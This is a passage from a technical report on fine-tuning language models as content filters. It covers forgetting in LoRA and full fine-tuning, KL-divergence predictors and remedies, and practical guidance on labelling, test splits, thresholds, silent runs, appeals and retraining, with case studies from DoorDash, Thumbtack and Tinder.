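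Training examples that contradict the model's expectations tend to cause the most forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting in each training step. The limit grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, so it is more than six times as high when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to tokens where the model was confident of one answer and the training example contained another. A filter's training data could contain many such tokens if the policy conflicts with the model's existing judgements, as when a community removes polite comments.

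### LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and maths

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on about 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers and, separately, on about 103 million tokens of maths problems. They tested the new skills on 164 programming problems and 1,319 school maths problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would average about 33%. The table shows the results after four epochs.

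| Method | Code: new skill | Code: general score | Maths: new skill | Maths: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% | 65.2% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 51.2% | 64.2% | 59.0% |

When trained on code, models lost about 12 points more general ability with full fine-tuning than with LoRA at rank 256, and learned slightly less code. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to match LoRA's best coding score, and by then its general score had fallen to 44.6%. On maths, the two methods lost about the same amount of general ability, and full fine-tuning learned a little more. The lower LoRA ranks, which most people use, preserved general ability when training on code, but the models learned much less code.

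How much general skill a model lost also depended on the training material. In a longer experiment with up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, full fine-tuning on Python code reduced the general score to 54.5%, while web pages about maths left it at 61.8%. The maths pages contain many ordinary English sentences, which may have kept the old skills in use. After two epochs on a mix of conversations, science questions and code, every model still scored about 65% or 66%.

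Biderman and colleagues gave LoRA and full fine-tuning each the learning rate that produced the best score on the new task. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods across many learning rates and found that, for every LoRA model, some fully tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This required the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in the original training. But on Llama-2-7B they tested only maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. They didn't retest code, where LoRA had its large advantage, on a model of that size. LoRA still does well among methods that train relatively few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them and found that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

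### Measuring how far the answers have moved

The size of the change in the weights seems an obvious way to predict forgetting, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it works poorly. A much better predictor was how far the tuned model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) · log(p₀(y) / p(y)), summed over all possible outputs y

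Here p₀ is the base model's probability for an output, p is the tuned model's, and the logarithm is natural. The result is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

Take a question with two correct answers, "4" and "four". The base model writes "4" 80% of the time and "four" 20% of the time. If a tuned model writes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.04

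If another tuned model writes "4" only 10% of the time and "four" 90% of the time, it is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9) = 1.664 − 0.301 ≈ 1.36

Both tuned models are always right, but the second has moved about 30 times as far from the base model. The measure isn't symmetric, and swapping the second model and the base model in the formula gives 1.15.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new skill and unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised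 fine-tuning, most sharply after maths training. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

To compare many possible predictors of skill loss, the researchers used a small network trained to recognise clothes in pictures and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many answers could be right. They then tuned the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The table shows how well each predictor matched that loss, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

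| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, adjusted for their importance | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights, unadjusted | 0.34 |

For the language models the fit was looser, at 0.71.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels calculated to move a network's outputs least caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on how far the outputs move than on the training method, at least in a small network.

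Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it starts from answers the model already gives. If the model writes "4" four times as often as "four" and both earn the same reward, training can remove the wrong answers without changing that ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use "four" pushes the model to reverse it. Training on the model's own answers seems to protect its old skills, rather than learning from mistakes. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

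Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved for a simplified classifier that copying a teacher's wording can cause errors on old tasks, even if the teacher is always right. Each class in their model has several equivalent words, and the word with the highest score decides the verdict. Suppose the teacher always uses the same word for "unsafe" but varies its words for "safe". Training raises the score of that "unsafe" word, which can then score highest on old questions whose correct answer is "safe". This can't happen in a filter with a single word for each class, so reinforcement learning probably has less of an advantage there.

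### How well these findings have held up

Later evidence for the KL rule is mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, models trained on maths became less helpful and less safe as KL divergence grew, although larger models lost less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one data set, but often a negative one on another, with only six measurements behind each correlation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old skills but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten nothing.

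Stronger evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause much more forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reproduced the forgetting from earlier comparisons and then trained with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On tool use, a model trained with gentler settings scored only 1 point lower on the new task and 9 points higher on general tests. On chemistry, choosing the settings by the new task alone gained 2.2 more points on that task but lost 7.1 more points on other tests.

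*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) explains why small steps do less damage even when training reaches the same loss. Doubling the size of a step moves the model's internal features twice as far but reduces the loss by less than twice as much. Suppose a small step cuts the loss by 10 units and moves the features by 1, while a step twice as large cuts it by 15 and moves them by 2. Cutting the loss by 30 then takes three small steps, which move the features by 3 in total, or two large ones, which move them by 4.

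A lower learning rate can do more damage to general skills. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason at length. After one epoch, its instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the competition maths score to 39.0%, most of the way to the higher-rate model's 44.3%, but raised the instruction-following score only to 41.6%.

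Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model writes an answer, such as coding, maths and following instructions, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Biderman and colleagues, who measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, may therefore have underestimated it. Some of the forgotten knowledge may still be in the model, which has become worse at using it. The stable scores thus count against *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes that knowledge as destroyed. Chat models can lose refusals faster than other skills, but in experiments by Guo and colleagues, refusals came back after as few as ten examples.

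### False statements, weaker reasoning and overtrained models

Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful if the examples contain facts it doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that a model learned such examples more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew. Once it had learned the new facts, it made more false statements about other things, plausibly because the examples teach a model to state facts it has no basis for.

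Fine-tuning can also weaken reasoning. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning made a model much worse at two sets of maths word problems, while reinforcement learning largely preserved its scores.

Some models are also harder to tune than others. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the small open model OLMo-1B did worse after instruction tuning if its original training had gone beyond 2.5 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such effect up to 3 trillion. Rofin and colleagues think the learning rate also matters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of the original training, which seems to make the model more sensitive to later changes. In SmolLM3, forgetting rose suddenly when its developers began to lower the rate. The evidence is a correlation and comes mostly from models with one to three billion weights.

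### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is replay, which adds old training material to the new examples so that the training loss also rises when old skills get worse. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay let very small models learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting of English, so training finished sooner. However, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the old data may not be available. Developers rarely publish all of it, so a team that downloads a model may need to have the original model write replacement text.

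Lowering the learning rate needs no extra data, but the team has to train several versions and test each one's old skills. Joshi and colleagues reduced this work by starting in the middle of a range of learning rates. They tried a lower rate if the general score had fallen by more than two points, and a higher one otherwise. This took 4 training runs per task instead of 21. They found the best setting on two of three tasks, and on the third their combined score for learning and retention was 2.7 points below the best. They would have made the same choices using only three of their nine tests, those for general knowledge, maths and refusals.

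LoRA can also limit forgetting, but at low ranks it may not learn a difficult task well enough, and at high ranks it forgets more.

A team can also average the tuned weights with the base model's:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_base + α · θ_tuned

With LoRA, averaging the tuned weights with the base weights gives W₀ + αBA, so the team can weaken the adapter after training by changing α. Averaging needs almost no computation and no old data, but the model usually loses some of what it has just learned. Merging raised Shieldstral's precision and lowered its recall, which is the kind of trade-off to expect, although its developers merged two tuned versions with a chat model instead of averaging one tuned version with its base.

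The last remedy is to train on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning does this but needs a way to score each answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by using the model as its own teacher. The model writes an answer, and a copy with the correct example in its prompt gives probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Joshi and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, using settings chosen for both learning and retention. The table shows percentage points gained on the new task and lost on general tests.

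| New task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | Self-distillation: gained | Self-distillation: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. It also needs more computation, because the model writes new answers throughout training. Saving the teacher's answers once and reusing them takes less computation, but *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the model then forgot more and learned the new skill less well.

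### What a filter can afford to lose

A filter that outputs only a score doesn't need to write well. The stable multiple-choice scores are encouraging because choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing an essay. But a filter still needs enough general knowledge to interpret the text it classifies. For example, it can't recognise fraud in a financial question if fine-tuning has removed its knowledge of the terms.

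Losing skill in languages other than English matters whenever users write in them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that multilingual understanding was among the skills that declined, and a team that tests its filter only in English wouldn't notice. The ability to follow instructions matters much more if the filter reads its policy from the prompt than if it has learned one fixed policy. A filter that has to explain its verdicts needs to keep its ability to write, and a second loss term like the one Yoon and colleagues used can help preserve that ability.

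Filters can also forget older filtering tasks when a team retrains them for new ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the fully tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, because the LoRA model had learned less to begin with.

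The general tests in these studies consist mostly of short questions, so the effect of fine-tuning on long inputs is harder to judge. A filter tuned on short posts might miss one harmful paragraph in a long document, even if its base model would have found it. A team that expects long documents should place harmful passages at different points in them and compare how often the filter and its base model find them.

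## How teams build, test and maintain a tuned filter

Tuning takes thousands of labelled examples and can damage a model, so a team should first find out whether it needs to tune one. In October 2026 ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, published a guide to this choice with the moderation company Musubi. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) lists four things to compare: a model's accuracy on the team's own policy, its cost at the team's volume, its speed, and how easily the team can steer it when the policy changes.

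### Deciding whether to tune

Speed and steerability can conflict. A large prompted model is easy to steer but can take seconds per message, which is too slow for live chat. A fixed classifier is fast but hard to steer. Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B is meant to offer both. It reads a policy and gives each category a score from 0 to 1 in a single pass, without writing an answer. A smaller version, described on Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* page, accepts either a fixed taxonomy or category names and short rules that the user types in. Speed and steerability don't guarantee accuracy. Shieldstral has both but raised many false alarms on Bluesky.

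A first check needs very little material. Participants in the workshop announced in ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) had to bring only the rules for one topic and three to five examples to run through several open models. That is too few examples to measure accuracy, but if the models disagree, the rule may be unclear. Finding this out early can save people from labelling thousands of examples under an unclear rule.

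*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to build a content filter: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. In the study, 37 non-programmers built personal filters for YouTube comments on political videos. Each participant labelled 100 comments as a test set, then had 15 minutes with each method. Prompting generally produced better filters sooner, mainly because of higher recall at similar precision. But the prompted filters often stopped improving within five minutes, and participants then tried pasting misclassified comments into the prompt or writing prompts that looked like rules.

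The participants didn't all prefer prompting. They found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it, and rules easiest for a specific topic or event. The study shows what someone can do in 15 minutes. A Reddit community with thousands of past decisions to train on is in a very different position.

Prompting seems to have failed at Thumbtack, a marketplace for home services such as plumbing and cleaning. According to *Fine-tuned LLM for Message Content Moderation and Trust & Safety* (2024), an entry in the software company ZenML's database of case studies, Thumbtack prompted two language models to review 1,000 messages, of which 10% were suspicious. The best prompts reached an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Tuning on a few thousand labelled messages helped considerably, and tuning on tens of thousands raised the AUC to 0.93.

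With only 100 suspicious messages, a measured AUC of 0.56 is compatible with anything from 0.50 to 0.62, so the prompts may have been no better than guessing. The gap to 0.93 is far too large to be chance. Part of it may come from the form of the answers, however. If the prompted models answered only yes or no, their AUC would be

AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

and 0.56 would mean that recall was just 12 points above the false-positive rate. A model that gives graded scores has more ways to rank messages correctly. Thumbtack's policy is also unusual, since it forbids asking for a job or proposing a partnership, and a general model has little reason to find either suspicious. ZenML doesn't name the models, which date from 2024 or earlier.

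In *AI Frontiers in Trust and Safety*, a talk on how the dating app Tinder tunes models to detect harm, Kumar (2024) first told the audience to try prompting an open model with a few examples, which "usually works pretty well" (transcript published by AI Engineer). Trying prompting before tuning seems right. A team can prompt a current model with its policy, score the verdicts on a labelled sample, and tune only if the results are too poor or the model is too slow or expensive.

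### A cheap model in front of an expensive one

Thumbtack kept its old filter, a small neural network that had struggled with sarcasm and implied threats. It adjusted the threshold so that the old filter clears obviously good messages and passes the other 20% to the tuned language model. Raghavan and Demsyn-Jones report in *Thumbtack Powering Safe, Smart Home Services on Databricks with GenAI* that precision rose 3.7-fold and recall 1.5-fold. They give no absolute values, but neither measure can exceed 100%, so the earlier precision was at most 27% and the earlier recall at most 67%.

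Anthropic's two-stage system combines models in a similar way, as does the chat filter at the delivery company DoorDash. Pereira writes in *SafeChat* that DoorDash's customers and couriers exchange more than 4 million chat messages a day. DoorDash wants to check each message before delivering it, but a language model took 2 to 10 seconds per message, so the company trained a small classifier that usually answers in under 100 milliseconds. If the classifier scores a message above 0.5 for "unsafe", as it does for less than 10% of messages, a prompted language model rates it separately for threats, profanity and sexual content.

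DoorDash asks for ratings instead of a yes or no because it responds differently to different degrees of harm. It masks a swear word, blocks an insult, and offers the affected person a free cancellation after a threat. In the most serious cases, DoorDash cancels the order. Ratings also let the team adjust one threshold without changing the others.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the language model can't catch anything the small classifier has already cleared. If the classifier passes on a share r₁ of the harmful messages and the language model flags a share r₂ of those, the recall of the whole system is

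r = r₁ × r₂

If the two stages catch 95% and 90% of the harmful messages they check, the filter catches 85.5% overall. DoorDash's classifier rated some abusive abbreviations safe, so it made no difference whether the language model understood them. The team had to collect examples and retrain the classifier.

An earlier version had three layers, and the first two cleared about 99.8% of messages as safe, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Content Moderation at Scale*. That is hard to reconcile with Pereira's statement that a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, the first two layers cleared at least four fifths of the unsafe messages. The moderation service that produced Pereira's estimate may have flagged a lot of harmless text, or the first two layers may have cleared a lot of abuse. Labelling a random sample of the cleared messages would show which explanation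 is right.

After the launch, safety incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly half. This result is more useful than a benchmark score because it measures harm to people. But it compares incidents before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the drop. Launching first in some randomly chosen cities would have separated the system's effect from the effects of those changes. The figure also covers the whole system, including the cancelled orders, and Pereira doesn't say how many harmless messages the system blocked.

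### Labelling examples twice

When violations are rare, even careful labellers can produce more false "harmful" labels than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a labeller wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. That makes 198 false labels and at most 100 true ones, so most of the "harmful" examples used to train the filter would be mislabelled.

If two people label every message and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only about 4 of the 9,900 harmless messages. They will disagree on about 390, which a third person has to settle. If the third person also mislabels 2% of messages, about 12 wrong labels remain instead of 198. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, and a second labeller won't reveal those errors. Chakrabarti and colleagues look for such ambiguity with "Binocular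 Labeling", which compares labels under two wordings of the same policy.

Experts are most useful for judging borderline cases. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes a way to find these cases among advertisements, fewer than 1% of which are clickbait. A language model labels a large set of ads, and software groups similar ones. Where the groups overlap, the software picks pairs of ads that are very alike but have different labels, and experts judge those pairs.

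DoorDash's first training set had few messages of moderate severity. It combined ordinary messages with ones that had led to complaints, and people mostly complain about very bad messages. As a result, the classifier learned to give scores close to 0 or 1, with little in between. The team then used a commercial moderation service, which was too slow for live chat, to find moderate examples.

### Splitting the test data by time and source

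Many teams set aside a random part of their data for testing. This can make a filter look better than it is. Spammers and harassers often send the same message many times with small changes, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set.

Suppose 40% of the harmful test messages are near-copies of training examples, and the filter catches all of those but only 60% of the rest. Its measured recall is

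0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%

When a new campaign starts, the filter will catch about 60% of its messages. The team can estimate this rate in advance by training on messages from January to June and testing on July messages that don't closely resemble any training example.

The team should also split the data by source, keeping at least one whole forum, customer group or outside data set out of training. If every test example comes from the same forum or labelling procedure as the training data, the filter can score well by learning patterns specific to that source. CoPE's lead over ShieldGemma on hate speech, for example, almost disappeared on a data set from other researchers.

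A team needs one test set that nobody uses to choose prompts, thresholds or the number of epochs. If the team tries twenty versions and picks the one with the best test score, some of that version's lead will be luck.

### Keeping the base model and the tuned weights apart

LoRA lets a team keep the tuned weights in a small separate file, called an adapter. Tinder trains separate adapters for different violations, such as spam and hate speech, and runs several on one graphics card with a shared base model, according to ZenML's *Scaling Trust and Safety Using LLMs at Tinder*. If the hate-speech adapter starts flagging too many harmless messages, the company can replace it without changing the spam filter.

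Some teams merge the adapter into the base weights, which can make the filter slightly faster. They should keep unmodified copies of the adapter and the original base weights so they can compare the two versions later and withdraw a bad update within minutes. They also need to record exactly which release of the base model the adapter belongs to, because an adapter contains additions to particular weights and may behave unpredictably on another release.

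### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Yelp (2024) reported good results for its tuned review filter on a data set with equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate reviews. This is a reasonable first test, but a team can't use it to set the threshold, because precision depends on how common violations are in real traffic.

A random sample of real traffic contains few violations, so it is more efficient to sort messages by score and label some from each band. Suppose a filter has scored a million messages, and reviewers label 500 random ones from each band:

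| Score | Messages | Harmful among 500 labelled | Estimated harmful in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Below 0.5 | 975,000 | 1 | 1,950 |

A threshold of 0.9 gives a precision of 80% and an estimated recall of 50%. Lowering it to 0.5 gives a precision of 24% and an estimated recall of 75%. The precision figures are fairly reliable, but the recall figures are not, because they depend on the single harmful message that reviewers found in a sample of 500 from the lowest band. With a sample that small, the 975,000 messages in the band could include anywhere from about 50 to 10,800 harmful ones, so the true recall at a threshold of 0.5 could be anywhere from 36% to 99%. The team should spend most of its remaining labelling effort on messages that score below 0.5, and should split that band further, since messages that score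 0.4 probably include more violations than messages that score 0.01.

### Running the filter silently

Before letting a filter block anything, a team can have it score live traffic and only record what it would have done. Anthropic did this with its probe for a month, and DoorDash collected scored messages for about a month and a half before acting on any. Such a trial shows how many flags reviewers would face each day and how often the filter is too slow, without false alarms harming anyone.

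Testing on content from users is also a good way to compare two versions of a filter. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated it on images uploaded by users and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, its precision was 20%. The new one would flag 520 images to find the same 200, a precision of about 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that its flags were about twice as likely to be right.

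This method needs labels only for the images that either version flags. If both versions find the same number of abusive images, they have the same recall, even if the total number of abusive images is unknown. But the method doesn't show how high that recall is, because reviewers never see the images that both versions miss.

One early partner, fal, had reviewers check the classifier's high-confidence flags, and they confirmed 72% as previously unknown abuse material. Precision at a lower threshold would presumably be worse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that organizations need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. Developers of similar classifiers have rarely published these figures.

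If a test on harmless items produces no false alarms at all, the true rate can still be above zero. With a false-positive rate of f, the chance that n independent harmless items all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 3,000 items, this chance drops to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless items, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 items, that limit is 0.1%. At DoorDash's volume, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 4,000 wrongly flagged messages a day. To show that the number is below about 400, the team would need to test 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. The calculation also assumes a random sample of the traffic, so 3,000 messages from a few dozen conversations would be much weaker evidence.

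Pereira considers about 1,000 past messages enough for testing a new set-up, because reviewers given more started to answer carelessly. That is enough to show whether a filter flags far too much, but too few to measure recall precisely. If 2% of the messages are unsafe, the sample contains only 20 of them, and a filter that catches 18 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 68% to 99%. Adding a separate set of several hundred known violations would help more than adding more random messages.

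A silent run can't show how people react to being blocked. They may switch to abbreviations or misspellings, so it makes sense to start blocking in a small random share of conversations and compare them with the rest.

### Appeals and complaints

People whose messages the filter blocks can tell the team about false alarms, but only if they know about the block and can appeal. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and moderators restore 60 posts. At least 6% of the removals were wrong. The true share could be much higher than 6%, because many people don't bother to appeal. It could also be much lower than the 60% found among the appeals, because people with a good case are more likely to try. Reviewing a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed would narrow the range. The reviewers shouldn't see the filter's score, which could influence them.

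Appeals don't show a team which harmful content its filter missed. The team hears about that from victims, if at all. At DoorDash, support staff report abusive messages that the filter let through, and the engineers look for a pattern and work out which model missed them. Many complaints were about disrespect, which the original categories didn't cover, so the team added a category for it.

Teams can find harm that nobody reports only by checking messages the filter has passed. Thumbtack has crowd workers review representative samples of content that its AI systems have approved, both before and after launch, according to ZenML. Raghavan and Demsyn-Jones add that the company tracks its models for data drift, meaning changes in the incoming text. A sudden change in the share of flagged messages is a useful warning, but a team needs labeled messages to tell a wave of abuse from a harmless new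 topic.

### Retraining when the rules change

DoorDash has trained its small classifier nine times. When a team retrains because the filter missed something, the old labels are still correct, so the team can just add new examples. A rule change is harder to handle because it makes some old labels wrong. If a forum starts to allow attacks on occupations, every post removed for attacking lawyers needs a new label. The team can find these posts quickly only if it recorded the rule behind each label.

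When a rule changes, retraining from the base model on the corrected data avoids two problems with continuing to train the current filter on a few hundred examples of the new rule. The current filter is already biased towards the old rule, and each further round of training can cause more forgetting, as it did when researchers trained BERT on several tasks in turn. HarmBench's developers restarted from the base model whenever they added data.

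The extra training takes only hours for a small model such as StrongREJECT's judge, but relabelling usually takes longer. In the meantime, a model that reads its policy from the prompt can enforce the new rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI uses its internal Safety Reasoner partly because updating a written policy in production is faster than retraining a classifier.

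### Tests before and after tuning

A before-and-after comparison is most informative when both versions of a filter judge the same items. Suppose the old and new versions judge the same 1,000 messages, and the new one corrects 50 of the old one's errors but makes 30 new ones. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher. With 80 changed verdicts, a difference of 20 is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The overall accuracy doesn't show the 30 new errors, and if most of them concern one language or group, the update may not be acceptable.

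Some faults come from the base model and survive tuning. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, measured one such fault using pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China. Perplexity's small filtering model, tuned from Alibaba's Qwen, rated the request about China 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of need for restriction. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, makes a patch for this bias and tested 17 models before and after applying it. The bias shrank by 46% to 82%, no model lost more than a point of accuracy, and the share of safe requests wrongly blocked rose by no more than 2 points in any model.

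Hirundo presents this as no loss of safety or accuracy, but a 2-point change can be large. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, 2 more points would triple its false alarms, from 10,000 to 30,000 per million harmless messages. A team should therefore decide before the test how large a change it will accept on each measure.

The table lists tests to run on the model before and after tuning. If the base model can't yet act as a filter, the team can compare the new filter with the one it replaces.

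| Test | Material | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | Recent random traffic, plus a separate set of known violations | Precision or recall falls under any one rule, even if the average rises |
| Output format | Ordinary, empty, very long and garbled messages | The model writes something other than a valid verdict |
| Matched pairs | The same text with only the country, religion or group changed | The scores within a pair move further apart |
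| Other languages | Real messages in every language that users write, not only translations | Misses or false alarms rise in languages with few training examples |
| General skills | New exceptions to a policy, harmful passages at different points in long documents, and writing tasks if the filter explains its verdicts | The model ignores the exception, misses the passage or writes worse explanations |
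| Refusals, if the model also chats | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with human labels for a sample of answers from both versions | The model complies with more harmful requests or refuses more harmless ones |
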